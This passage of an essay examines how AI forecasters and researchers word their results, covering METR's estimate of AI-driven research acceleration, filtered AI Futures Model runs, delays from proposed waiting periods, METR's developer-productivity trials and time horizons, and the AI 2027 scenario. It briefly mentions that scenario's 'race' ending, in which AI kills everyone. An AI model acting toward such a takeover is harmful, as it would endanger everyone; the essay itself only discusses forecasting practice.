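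An acceleration of 1.7 was far above what the authors' model had led them to expect. Even the most aggressive of their August distributions, which used Kokotajlo's parameters, gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-caused acceleration of at least 1.7 in November. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up this year, of only 1.15 to 1.3.

A revision to the model may explain part of the miss. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later than the AI 2027 model had. A significant reason was that its developers now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. METR's estimate contradicts the model's assumptions about this earlier speedup.

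To bring the model into line with METR, the authors left its parameter distributions unchanged and filtered the runs, keeping only those in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. They took the new dates from these runs. They also used several simpler methods.

| Method | Date for SAR | What the date depends on |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered | February 2027 | An AI-caused acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026 |
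| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 | No further speed-up from automation; the month depends on whether the parameters vary |
| Extra research speed gained per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 | July if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, December if staff reports are accurate |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | No further speed-up from automation |
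| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | Software improvements alone can sustain an acceleration |
| Growth in staff's self-reported productivity | Mid-2028 | Staff reports, which may be too high, and steady exponential growth, which may be too slow |

Each date is a central estimate with its own uncertainty, and several of the methods use data from the same company, so the spread of about 16 months between the dates isn't an uncertainty range. After weighing the estimates, all the authors expected SAR to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. thezvi discussed the same results and put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

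### What filtering does to the forecast

Filtering treats the 1.7 as known, but it comes from two judgements, one with a range of 1.3 to 3 and the other little more than a guess. Even if the 80% were exactly right, METR's range would imply an AI-caused acceleration of 1.2 to 2.4. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

When evidence is this uncertain, a forecaster can use it to reweight the runs instead of deleting most of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4% of a model's runs are fast and 96% are slow, and that METR would be six times as likely to report what it did in a fast world as in a slow one. The odds of a fast world then rise from 1:24 to 1:4, so its probability rises from 4% to 20%. Deleting the slow runs would raise it to 100%. To justify even odds, the report would have to be 24 times as likely in a fast world as in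 a slow one.

This example treats the model's 4% as the actual probability, but the authors had good reason to doubt it. Suppose they had earlier given a 20% chance that the model was badly wrong, and that an acceleration of 1.7 would have had a 30% chance in that case. The probability that the model is sound and the acceleration is 1.7 is then 0.8 × 4% = 3.2%, and the probability that the model is badly wrong and the acceleration is 1.7 is 0.2 × 30% = 6%. Once they accept the 1.7, the chance that the model is badly wrong rises from 20% to 65%. This is a reason to change the forecast a lot, but also to distrust the surviving runs, because they come from a model that is probably badly wrong.

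Fewer than 400 of every 10,000 runs with Kokotajlo's parameters would reach 1.7, and these surviving runs also tend to have extreme values for whatever drives acceleration. In the median surviving run, AI's research taste already matched that of a median human researcher in September 2026. This is partly why the filtered model gives an earlier date than the straight-line extrapolation. If Anthropic's acceleration has a cause that the model leaves out, the filter will still select runs with extreme values for the parameters the model does have, and those values will carry forward into 2027. The claim about research taste concerns AI systems that already exist, so researchers with access to them could test it.

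Adding a second filter, an AI-caused acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, moved the dates later. Together, the two filters imply that the extra speed from AI grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling about every 3.3 months. This is fast, but slower than in the typical run that passed the first filter, where AI was adding less than 20% to the pace of progress in May and its contribution then rose abruptly. Matching a model to one recent value can select runs with the wrong past, and matching it to an earlier value as well can help exclude them.

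Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the topic urgent. They said that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. They reached no strong conclusions about why the model went wrong, and called their analysis of this highly preliminary. The February 2027 date deserves less weight than their broader judgement, which also drew on methods that don't need the filter.

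### Doubts about the 1.7

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, withdrew part of an earlier endorsement of METR's findings. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. Tadepalli thinks such growth is very likely, because a company has good reason to let its researchers run more experiments when they become more productive.

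A later post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), puts this into a formula of Greenblatt's:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

When Tadepalli lets research compute grow in proportion to AI's help, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to below 50%. At exactly 50%, the AI-caused acceleration is the square root of 2, or about 1.4, and filtering on 1.4 would keep slower runs. The distinction between acceleration from AI and acceleration from extra compute matters to a forecast because buying chips takes money and time that copying software doesn't. This holds even though AI arguably caused the extra compute too, since Anthropic would not have needed it otherwise.

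Tadepalli also uses a survey from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. In Greenblatt's formula, losing 30% of compute cuts progress by 15%, and researchers have to be about 1.3 times as productive to make up for it. Tadepalli calculates that this productivity gain would speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.10 to 1.12. To get a factor of about 1.6 from AI's help with labour alone, researchers would have to work 7 times as fast. A company in that position should prefer losing 91% of its experimental compute to losing its AI.

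The survey can't settle the matter for Anthropic. It covers another company, and by Tadepalli's account the comparison was with an older model, GPT-5.2, so the answers leave out whatever help GPT-5.2 gave. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be above 1.12, but not by much. Since a credible critic puts the input so much lower, it would have helped if the authors had published the filtered dates for 1.2 and 1.4 next to the date for 1.7.

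### How much a waiting period delays AI

By December, forecasters were using the AI Futures Model to evaluate policies. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait, and it had delayed a pretraining run by six weeks. Lifland (2026) estimated the effects on 1 December in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Gould and Bostock (2026) followed on 2 December with *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

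| Policy | Milestone | Delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | SAR | About 2 months | Lifland |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | TED-AI | About 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| Wait of 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Wait of 14 days | SAR | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| Wait of 14 days | TED-AI | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| Wait of 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
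| One pretraining run delayed by 6 weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |

Gould and Bostock explain that the waits have limited effect because research continues with the company's best deployed model, which is only slightly behind the new one. The delay can still exceed the length of the wait, presumably because each improved model has to wait in turn and the lost time adds up before later milestones. Postponing one pretraining run has much less effect because the rest of the research continues.

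The two sets of estimates are consistent, since 126 days is a little over four months, which is within Lifland's range for TED-AI. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, so the agreement is evidence that both teams ran it in similar ways. An error in the model's equations would affect both sets of estimates.

Gould and Bostock state this dependence in their opening paragraph, which describes the 126 days as a result "in the AI Futures Project's most recent takeoff model" and also rounds it to "about four months". Their title omits both the condition and the rounding. Many people see only the title, on a forum or in a link, and will take it as a prediction about the world that is exact to the day.

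A model can estimate a delay more precisely than a date. The modeller runs the model with and without the wait on the same parameters and subtracts one date from the other, which partly cancels any error that moves both dates. The model's date for SAR moved by years in November, but that alone is not a reason to dismiss the 126 days. Some error remains because the length of the delay depends on how fast AI would otherwise have improved during takeoff. Lifland warns that his estimates of 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months are highly uncertain and are medians of wide distributions.

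The policy is also uncertain. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, notes that waiting periods can differ in how long they last, what they block, and when they start. A rule could block only internal use of a new model or also the training of its successor, and the wait could be counted from the first saved version of the model or the last. Lifland assumed the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid some of the delay by improving its models in small steps.

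With this much left open, "about four months" is as precise as the evidence allows, and "a few months" would be safer. Rounding doesn't weaken Gould and Bostock's argument that the proposal wouldn't provide the extra "year or two" Amodei had hoped for from pacing AI development. The extra time from a 60-day wait would have to be almost three times the model's estimate to reach even one year. Reporting that margin tells readers more than the extra digits do.

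The range of 2 to 3 days for the pretraining delay has a similar problem. Lifland believes the model slightly underestimates this delay. If the error could be a day or two, the range is too narrow, and "probably less than a week" would be a better summary.

### Wording

The condition a result depends on belongs in the same sentence as the number, and in the title if the number is there. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, does this with the subtitle "If acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Readers learn that the one-year figure comes from an extrapolation, what the extrapolation assumes, and that Cotra considers it naive. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, states his condition just as clearly when he opens his argument for shorter timelines with "If we take the METR report at face value".

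If a forecast and its condition are in separate sentences, someone quoting the forecast can easily drop the condition. When Kokotajlo announced the November update, he wrote that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 after all. He then said that most of the post analysed METR's report, and began the next sentence with "If they're right". Mother Jones quoted the first sentence and the last, and replaced everything between them with an ellipsis. In the last sentence, he said he was scared, sad and angry.

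The table gives three published phrases and a version of each that says what kind of statement it is.

| Writer | Published wording | Clearer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Gould and Bostock | "would delay ASI by only 126 days" | In the AI Futures Project's model, delays superintelligence by about four months |
| Lifland and colleagues | "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" | We now expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, largely because of METR's report |
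| thezvi | Kokotajlo "had as ~4% to happen" | The model with Kokotajlo's parameters gave less than 4% |

In the third row, thezvi reported a model's output as Kokotajlo's belief. Kokotajlo's own probability may have been higher or lower than the model's.

A verb such as "expect" or "guess" shows readers that an overall judgement comes from a person. *how quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* is a good example. It uses "guess" to say that a software intelligence explosion will probably (about 60%) compress more than 3 years of AI progress into less than one. It gives about 20% to compressing more than 10 years into one. Both thresholds are definite, and the percentages are round. The paper also specifies that it counts only progress from better software, measured against the recent pace from software and computing power together.

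### Ranges and rounding

Ranges that look alike can mean different things. METR's 1.3 to 3 expresses one organisation's uncertainty about one quantity. The 35% to 65% for TED-AI seems to be the spread of several authors' probabilities. Lifland's 3.5 to 5 months is a range of medians, probably because the proposed wait runs from 60 to 90 days. The uncertainty around each median is much wider. A forecaster can prevent confusion by adding a few words, such as "80% interval", "across the authors" or "for waits of 60 and 90 days".

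If several ranges are available, the one that includes the most sources of uncertainty should come first. In the November update, the filtered model's range would cover only runs that match the 1.7, so quoting it alone would leave out the uncertainty about the 1.7 and the possibility that the model is wrong.

A simple test for rounding is to change a doubtful choice and see which parts of the result stay the same. The extrapolation of research taste gives July or September 2027, depending on whether it allows for uncertain parameters. The month changes with that choice, so the text should say "the second half of 2027". The exact output still belongs in an appendix or the code, so that people who rerun the model can check that they got the same result.

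### Sensitivity results

A sensitivity result should give the old and new values of the input that changed, and the output for each. The result holds only for the settings that stayed fixed. Kokotajlo tested constant doublings and got 2034 for the Automated Coder, but a forum user got 2042 on the project's website by making the time horizon grow exponentially with training compute. So "constant doublings delay the coder until 2034" is true only with Kokotajlo's other parameters.

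ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, reports a change to the November model especially clearly. ronbodkin splits research taste into two skills. One is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold at full scale, which AI can learn from quick feedback. The other is judging whether a test score reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to check. The AI Futures Model has research taste improve by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. ronbodkin keeps that rate for the first skill but lowers it to 0.5 for the second, and TED-AI arrives in February 2029.

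With the second skill also at 3, ronbodkin's model gives June 2027, a month before the AI Futures Project's median. Because the rebuilt model nearly reproduces the original date, readers can attribute most of the 20-month difference to this assumption rather than to some other change in the model. Both the 0.5 and the 3 are assumptions, but readers who disagree with the later date can now identify which number to dispute.

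## Stating what a study does not establish

People often overstate a study's results when they repeat them. They cite a trial of a few programmers as evidence about programmers in general, or a test on software tasks as a test of all work. Authors often try to prevent this with a general caveat, such as "these results may not generalise", but that is true of every study, so readers can't tell which conclusion to drop. It is more useful to name the conclusions readers might wrongly draw and explain why each one doesn't follow.

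### METR's trial of AI coding tools

In the first half of 2025, METR tested whether AI made experienced programmers faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and a typical task took about two hours.

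Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, then forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Choosing the tasks beforehand matters because AI can increase the number of tasks or lines of code without more work getting done. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

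Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The 19% comes from a statistical model that corrects for task difficulty, because the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Comparing average times directly gives 34%.

The study found a slowdown, but the developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics predicted a cut of 39% and experts in machine learning 38%. The developers misjudged AI's effect even though they were reasonably good at telling long tasks from short ones (the correlation between their forecast and actual times was about 0.6).

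### Six conclusions that don't follow

Becker and colleagues warn readers in general terms not to overgeneralise. They also list six claims for which they say they provide no evidence.

| Claim | Why the trial doesn't support it |
|---|---|
| AI doesn't speed up many or most software developers | These developers and projects may not represent most software work |
| AI doesn't speed up people in other fields | The trial covered only software |
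| AI won't soon speed up developers in this same setting | Progress is hard to predict and has been fast |
| No better use of the existing tools would speed up these developers | Better prompts, more computing or training on a project's code might help |
| Developers with much more AI experience wouldn't be faster | Much more practice might help |
| AI didn't speed up these developers on any task | Some developers seem to have worked faster with AI |

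The first row shows that the 19% slowdown may not apply to a manager's staff if they are starting a small new project. In the trial, AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best, which is a reason to expect a different result on a new project.

"Does not establish" would be more accurate than "no evidence", which goes slightly too far. Someone who had expected AI to save every developer 39% of their time should expect a little less after this trial, even for developers unlike the 16 in it. Becker and colleagues also treat the slowdown as some evidence that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in practice.

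METR also examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. It found evidence for five and against six, and couldn't tell for the other ten. One of those ten was that developers who rely heavily on AI might be less likely to join such a study, which became the main problem when METR tried to repeat the trial.

### Later results and citations

METR started a second study in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers' tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and that the new developers' tasks took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

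METR considers these figures very weak evidence of how much AI helps. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Since the missing tasks were the ones where AI would help most, METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates. It also thinks, partly from talking to participants, that AI was helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before. The third row of the original list had covered this possibility.

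Other methods gave higher figures but measured different things. METR (2026) had an AI model read 5,305 records of seven of its staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold across the seven staff members. These figures cover only the tasks on which they used Claude Code, so they don't show how much faster anyone did their whole job. In its May survey, METR looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two, and concluded that both were exaggerating.

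People who cited the trial often dropped the details that limit it. Shein (2025), in *Surprise Research Finding*, mentions experienced open-source developers in the first sentence, but the headline says only that developers using AI take 19% longer. The article also says that developers and experts both expected a 24% time saving, although the experts had predicted nearly 40%. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* describes the trial as a finding about "coding agents". Cursor included an agent, but a reader in 2026 would probably picture the far more capable tools of that year.

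Corrections can also overstate what a study found. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, rightly objected to posts that presented the second study as proof of an 18% productivity boost. But Bowley also wrote that developers "won't work without" AI, whereas METR thought the problem affected a minority of developers and tasks. METR's own wording probably added to the confusion, because it reported "a speedup of -18%", which literally means a slowdown.

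### What a time horizon doesn't mean

In January 2026, one of the main authors of METR's time-horizon research published a list of misreadings. METR's note rejects these, among others:

- *The figure is precise.* METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.
- *It applies to all work.* Horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter.
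- *People can hand over any task shorter than the horizon.* Some work is worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.
- *Doubling the horizon doubles the amount of automation.* The AI may need half as many interventions, but each may take more human work because the remaining failures are more complex.
- *An AI with a three-year horizon could replace an employee for three years.* METR has no tasks in which the AI works back and forth with a person, so its data can't show whether such an AI would need a manager.

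The note also warns against treating the 80% horizon as a separate finding. METR calculates it from h and β, using a formula that works for any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The formula gives an answer even without data to support it. If h is 16 hours, the 99% horizon is just under 10 minutes when β is 1 and 6 seconds when β is 0.5. According to the January note, a real estimate at 99% would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, which is more than METR's whole suite of 228. It would also need almost no faulty tasks. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no AI could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would be zero.

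The note's author still defends the long-run growth rate. Time horizons have risen by several orders of magnitude, so whether GPT-2's was half a second or three seconds barely changes that rate. A list of a study's limits should also state which conclusions still hold, or readers may dismiss the whole study.

### Naam's comparison with real research work

Data from inside AI companies now give a rough idea of how far the horizon is from AI's performance on real work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculated in November 2026 that AI completes research tasks of up to about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. A popular rule of thumb, that the horizon doubles for every five points on Epoch's index, gives horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. The AI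 2027 scenario was off by a factor of more than 100. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

The figures in OpenAI's November report allow a rough check. The first two rows of the table are OpenAI's estimates. The horizons come from fitting METR's curve to those estimates, assuming that typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

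| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October 80% horizon agrees with Naam's figure of 16 minutes. The match is partly luck, because the horizon comes from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those it is based on, and two success rates aren't enough to tell whether the curve has the right shape. But the horizon is also consistent with an earlier OpenAI figure that Naam quoted in September, 86% success on tasks of less than 15 minutes.

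Whether the gap is widening depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own version of Epoch's index has been rising by 16.4 points a year. At that rate, with five points per doubling, the horizon should double every 3.7 months. The actual 50% horizon grew somewhat more slowly, and the 80% horizon barely moved. Agents became much better at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones. Google has published data for only one period, which isn't enough to show a trend.

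Several things could explain part of the difference in level. METR timed skilled professionals, but Naam acknowledges that specialists in a particular field may work up to 10 times as fast. If OpenAI's task lengths are based on specialists' speed and METR's aren't, the factor of 33 could shrink to about 3, which is less than two doublings. Naam also compares real work with an extrapolation rather than with METR's published results. Naam reports that METR's 80% horizon for Mythos was 3 to 4 hours, or 11 to 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, though Mythos is an older model from another company.

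In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and left out the uncertain cases. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that part of the rise in success rates since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. These changes could bias the trend upward if researchers have learned which tasks suit the agents, or downward if they have started to give them harder ones.

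Forecasters can also allow for a gap in level when they choose how long a horizon AI needs before it can replace programmers. Lifland's median was about 125 years of working time, which leaves plenty of room for benchmarks to overstate AI's abilities. A gap in growth rate would be more damaging, because it would make the forecast dates too early even if forecasters chose the right threshold.

AI can speed up research without working reliably alone, which is the strongest answer to Naam. METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI that people still supervise, so AI can have a short 80% horizon and still speed up research a lot. However, METR's latest tests support Naam's point about messy work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that growth is still exponential on some tasks, but METR's staff judged none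 of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

Naam has good evidence that benchmark extrapolations greatly overstate how long a research task AI can do reliably on its own. That evidence doesn't establish that AI contributes little to research or that the forecast dates are wrong. Naam conceded in September that the comparison wasn't like for like, and that concession should appear next to the factors of 33 and 41.

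### Six kinds of limit

Most sentences that overstate a result about AI do so in one of six ways. The first example in the table is Shein's headline, and the others are invented.

| Limit | Overreaching sentence | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Other populations | Developers using AI take 19% longer on tasks | Sixteen experienced developers took about 19% longer with early-2025 AI on projects they knew well |
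| Other tasks | AI can do any job that takes a person five hours | Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds about half the time on software tasks of roughly five hours, though the true figure could be 2 hours or 20 |
| Later models | AI tools slow experienced developers down | AI tools slowed METR's developers in early 2025, but METR thinks AI was helping developers more a year later |
| Causes | Better models doubled the success rate of OpenAI's agents | Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46%, and changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise |
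| Real-world effects | AI agents have tripled OpenAI's research output | OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday in August, with an unknown effect on research output |
| Dates beyond the data | AI will do month-long projects by 2030 | If horizons keep doubling every 6 to 7 months, AI will succeed about half the time on month-long software tasks like METR's in 2030 |

An average success rate can hide differences between types of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of those to write code for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. Someone who wants to know whether AI can do a particular job should use the rate for the nearest category, not the overall rate.

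A causal claim needs a comparison that isolates the suspected cause. METR assigned tasks at random, so it could attribute the slowdown to the availability of AI, though not to any one feature of the tools. OpenAI compared March with October, but the models, the tasks and the researchers' habits may all have changed between those months.

Activity is also easy to mistake for results. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI hasn't shown that 3.1 times as much agent time produces 3.1 times as much science. OpenAI's researchers were running a record number of experiments in August, but they also had much more computing power, so the record can't be attributed to the agents alone.

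### Whether long lists inform readers

Long lists of limits can protect authors more than they inform readers, because whatever a later study finds, the authors can point to a line that allowed for it. METR's list of six claims comes after the paper's references, where most people who heard about the 19% will never have looked. Readers don't always take in METR's published intervals either. Lee quotes METR's David Rein, who felt the need to add, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

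The objection holds against vague lists. An author risks nothing by writing "Results may differ in other settings", because it can never turn out false. "The true speed-up is probably larger than our estimate" is more useful because it could be wrong and readers can act on it. Authors should give the direction and rough size of each limit where they can, as METR did when it wrote that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter.

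When authors state a limit without estimating its effect, readers have to guess how much it matters. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin praises METR for disclosing how its tasks differ from real work, for example through automatic scoring and loose limits on resources, but concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. A reply on Transformer's site asks such critics to predict exactly how far the trend will and won't carry over to other work. Authors could make the same prediction when they list their limits.

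Where a study states its limits also matters. METR (2025) explains that its staff expected people to share the trial's main graph without reading the paper, so they fitted as much context as they could into the title and subtitle. They had learned from the time-horizon paper, which many people took to cover all tasks even though it discussed that limit at length. METR later wished the blog post had been clearer.

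An author can also use caveats to play down an awkward result. METR considered a title about developers overestimating their speed-up, because that finding had stronger evidence and was more likely to hold elsewhere. The staff decided that this title would underplay the slowdown, which was a real effect in their data and was in tension with their own work on time horizons.

Most studies need only two or three limits next to the main number, and the rest can go in an appendix. The trial's limits could read: "We tested 16 experienced developers using early-2025 AI on projects they knew well. We don't know whether AI slows most developers down, or whether newer tools would slow these developers."

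## Keeping scenarios apart from forecasts

A forecast can be as short as a date with a range around it. Scenario writers also have to describe how the world gets there, so they must decide what companies, governments and AI systems do at each stage. The foreword to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) recommends this as a way to notice overlooked questions, and compares it to the US military gaming out a conflict over Taiwan.

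A story reads much the same whatever its purpose, so writers need to state what they are claiming. The purpose also determines which objections are fair.

| Purpose | What the authors claim | A fair objection |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Events will probably go roughly like this | Events will probably go differently |
| Most likely path | No other path described in this much detail is more likely | Some other path is more likely |
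| Plan | People should try to make this happen | It wouldn't work, or nobody could bring it about |
| Stress test | This could happen, and a good policy should survive it | It couldn't happen |

Readers also need to know how probable the authors think the story is, and which events they assumed at the start. Suppose a story begins with a treaty that has a 10% chance of being adopted and, if adopted, an 80% chance of preventing a disaster. The whole story has a probability of 8%, but a reader who skips the opening will remember the 80%.

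### Ten likely steps

Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The table gives the result for other stories.

| Chance of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

The condition "once the earlier ones have happened" matters because if each step has a 90% chance when considered alone, the probability of all ten happening could be anywhere from 0 to 90%. It would be 90% if all ten had the same cause, such as AI learning to do programmers' jobs, so that they happened or failed together. It would be zero if exactly one step always failed and each step was equally likely to fail. Authors who give probabilities for separate steps should therefore say whether each probability assumes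 that the earlier steps have happened.

*AI 2027* has far more than ten steps. It dates four milestones to the month, from a superhuman coder in March 2027 to artificial superintelligence in December, and adds spies, elections and political maneuvering. Some details are there only because a story needs them. For example, the Pentagon pays the leading AI company through a particular type of contract, but Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a footnote that they aren't at all confident this is the most likely arrangement.

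A detailed scenario is very unlikely to happen exactly as written, but that is a weak objection to its broad message, because many different stories can end the same way. If 200 mutually exclusive stories each had a probability of 0.25%, and all of them ended with AI taking over AI research by 2030, that ending would have a probability of at least 50%. Showing that one detail is unlikely therefore does little to lower the probability of the ending. Likewise, an author can't use good evidence for the ending to support the details. The most useful probability to report is usually the one for the broad claim, with a note on which details the authors would defend.

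### The year in AI 2027

AI 2027 calls its story a best guess and gives predictive accuracy as its goal, but also describes the story as one of many possible futures. "Most likely path" is therefore the closest label, though it fits only the "race" ending, in which AI kills everyone. That ending was written first, by continuing with whatever seemed most plausible. The "slowdown" ending was written afterwards from the same branching point, and is the most likely way the team could find for humans to stay in control. Semafor later summarised the whole project as a prediction that humanity doesn't make it, which leaves out the second ending.

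The year also needed a label. In the first footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland explained that the story depicted "something like our mode" (their most probable date), and that their median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they gave it even odds of arriving, were somewhat later. The footnote gave neither the medians nor the probability of 2027, and referred readers to the separate timelines forecast for details. At the time, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027, the title year, when the team began the first draft in January 2024.

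AI 2027 describes the speed of events within 2027 as roughly its authors' median guess, and says the same progress could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. That progress could therefore take five years, or about ten weeks. The December date for superintelligence combines a modal starting year with a median pace, although a reader told that the scenario shows the authors' "mode" might reasonably apply that word to the date.

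AI 2027 is more careful in the notes beside its story. It says that events up to the end of 2026 are largely based on extending past trends, and that later ones are much less certain. By October 2027, it is guessing the strategy of AIs that are smarter than people, which it compares to predicting the moves of a far better chess player. Putting these warnings next to the months they apply to is good practice, because a single label for the whole story would have been wrong for much of it.

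Spoken summaries had no such notes. In The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), published at the launch, Kokotajlo predicts AI that is better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so". Most readers would think he expected it by then, although he thought a later date slightly more likely than not. In November 2025, the authors added a paragraph to the foreword explaining that they didn't know when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later. They could have prevented much of the confusion in April with two sentences under the title: "We chose 2027 because it is the single most likely year for AGI. Daniel's even-odds date is 2028 and Eli's is 2031."

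### The newspaper reports of January 2026

After AI Futures Project released its new model in December 2025, several newspapers reported that the people behind AI 2027 had postponed their date. The group replied in January with AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which lists three kinds of error:

- The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had been confident of a milestone in 2027.
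- The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old mode with the new model's date when every parameter is at its median. The Post also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians.
- The same four newspapers took the date that first appeared on the model's website for Kokotajlo's view, when it came from Lifland's parameters.

The medians in the clarification show how much these errors matter. The table places a forecast for a year in the middle of that year, as the group does.

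| Comparison for AGI | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median with his own | Mid-2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median with his own | Mid-2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years |
| The story's year with Kokotajlo's median | Mid-2027 | December 2030 | 3.5 years |
| The story's year with Lifland's median | Mid-2027 | January 2035 | 7.5 years |

Kokotajlo's forecast moved 2.5 years later. Comparing a mode with a median makes that delay look a year longer, and confusing the two men's forecasts as well makes it look like 7.5 years. The newspapers were right that both men had moved their dates later, but a 2.5-year change in a forecast with such a wide range is much less newsworthy than a 7.5-year change.

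AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame. It called the comparison of modes with medians wrong "but tricky", because the authors hadn't reported their new mode or their old medians very prominently. It also made Kokotajlo's parameters the website's defaults, although a note in the top left corner had already identified the old defaults as Lifland's. This was sensible because many visitors will assume the first number on a website is its best-known author's forecast.

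The clarification also separates the median date from the date the model gives when every parameter is at its median. The two can differ significantly, because a few extreme parameter values can bring a date forward or push it back by much more than typical ones do. A journalist who wants to report a change of mind needs the same statistic, for the same milestone, from the same person, at both dates. If the forecasters publish all of that in one table, as this group eventually did, the journalist doesn't have to reconstruct it. (The January dates are themselves out of date, since both authors moved their forecasts earlier during 2026.)

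### AI 2040

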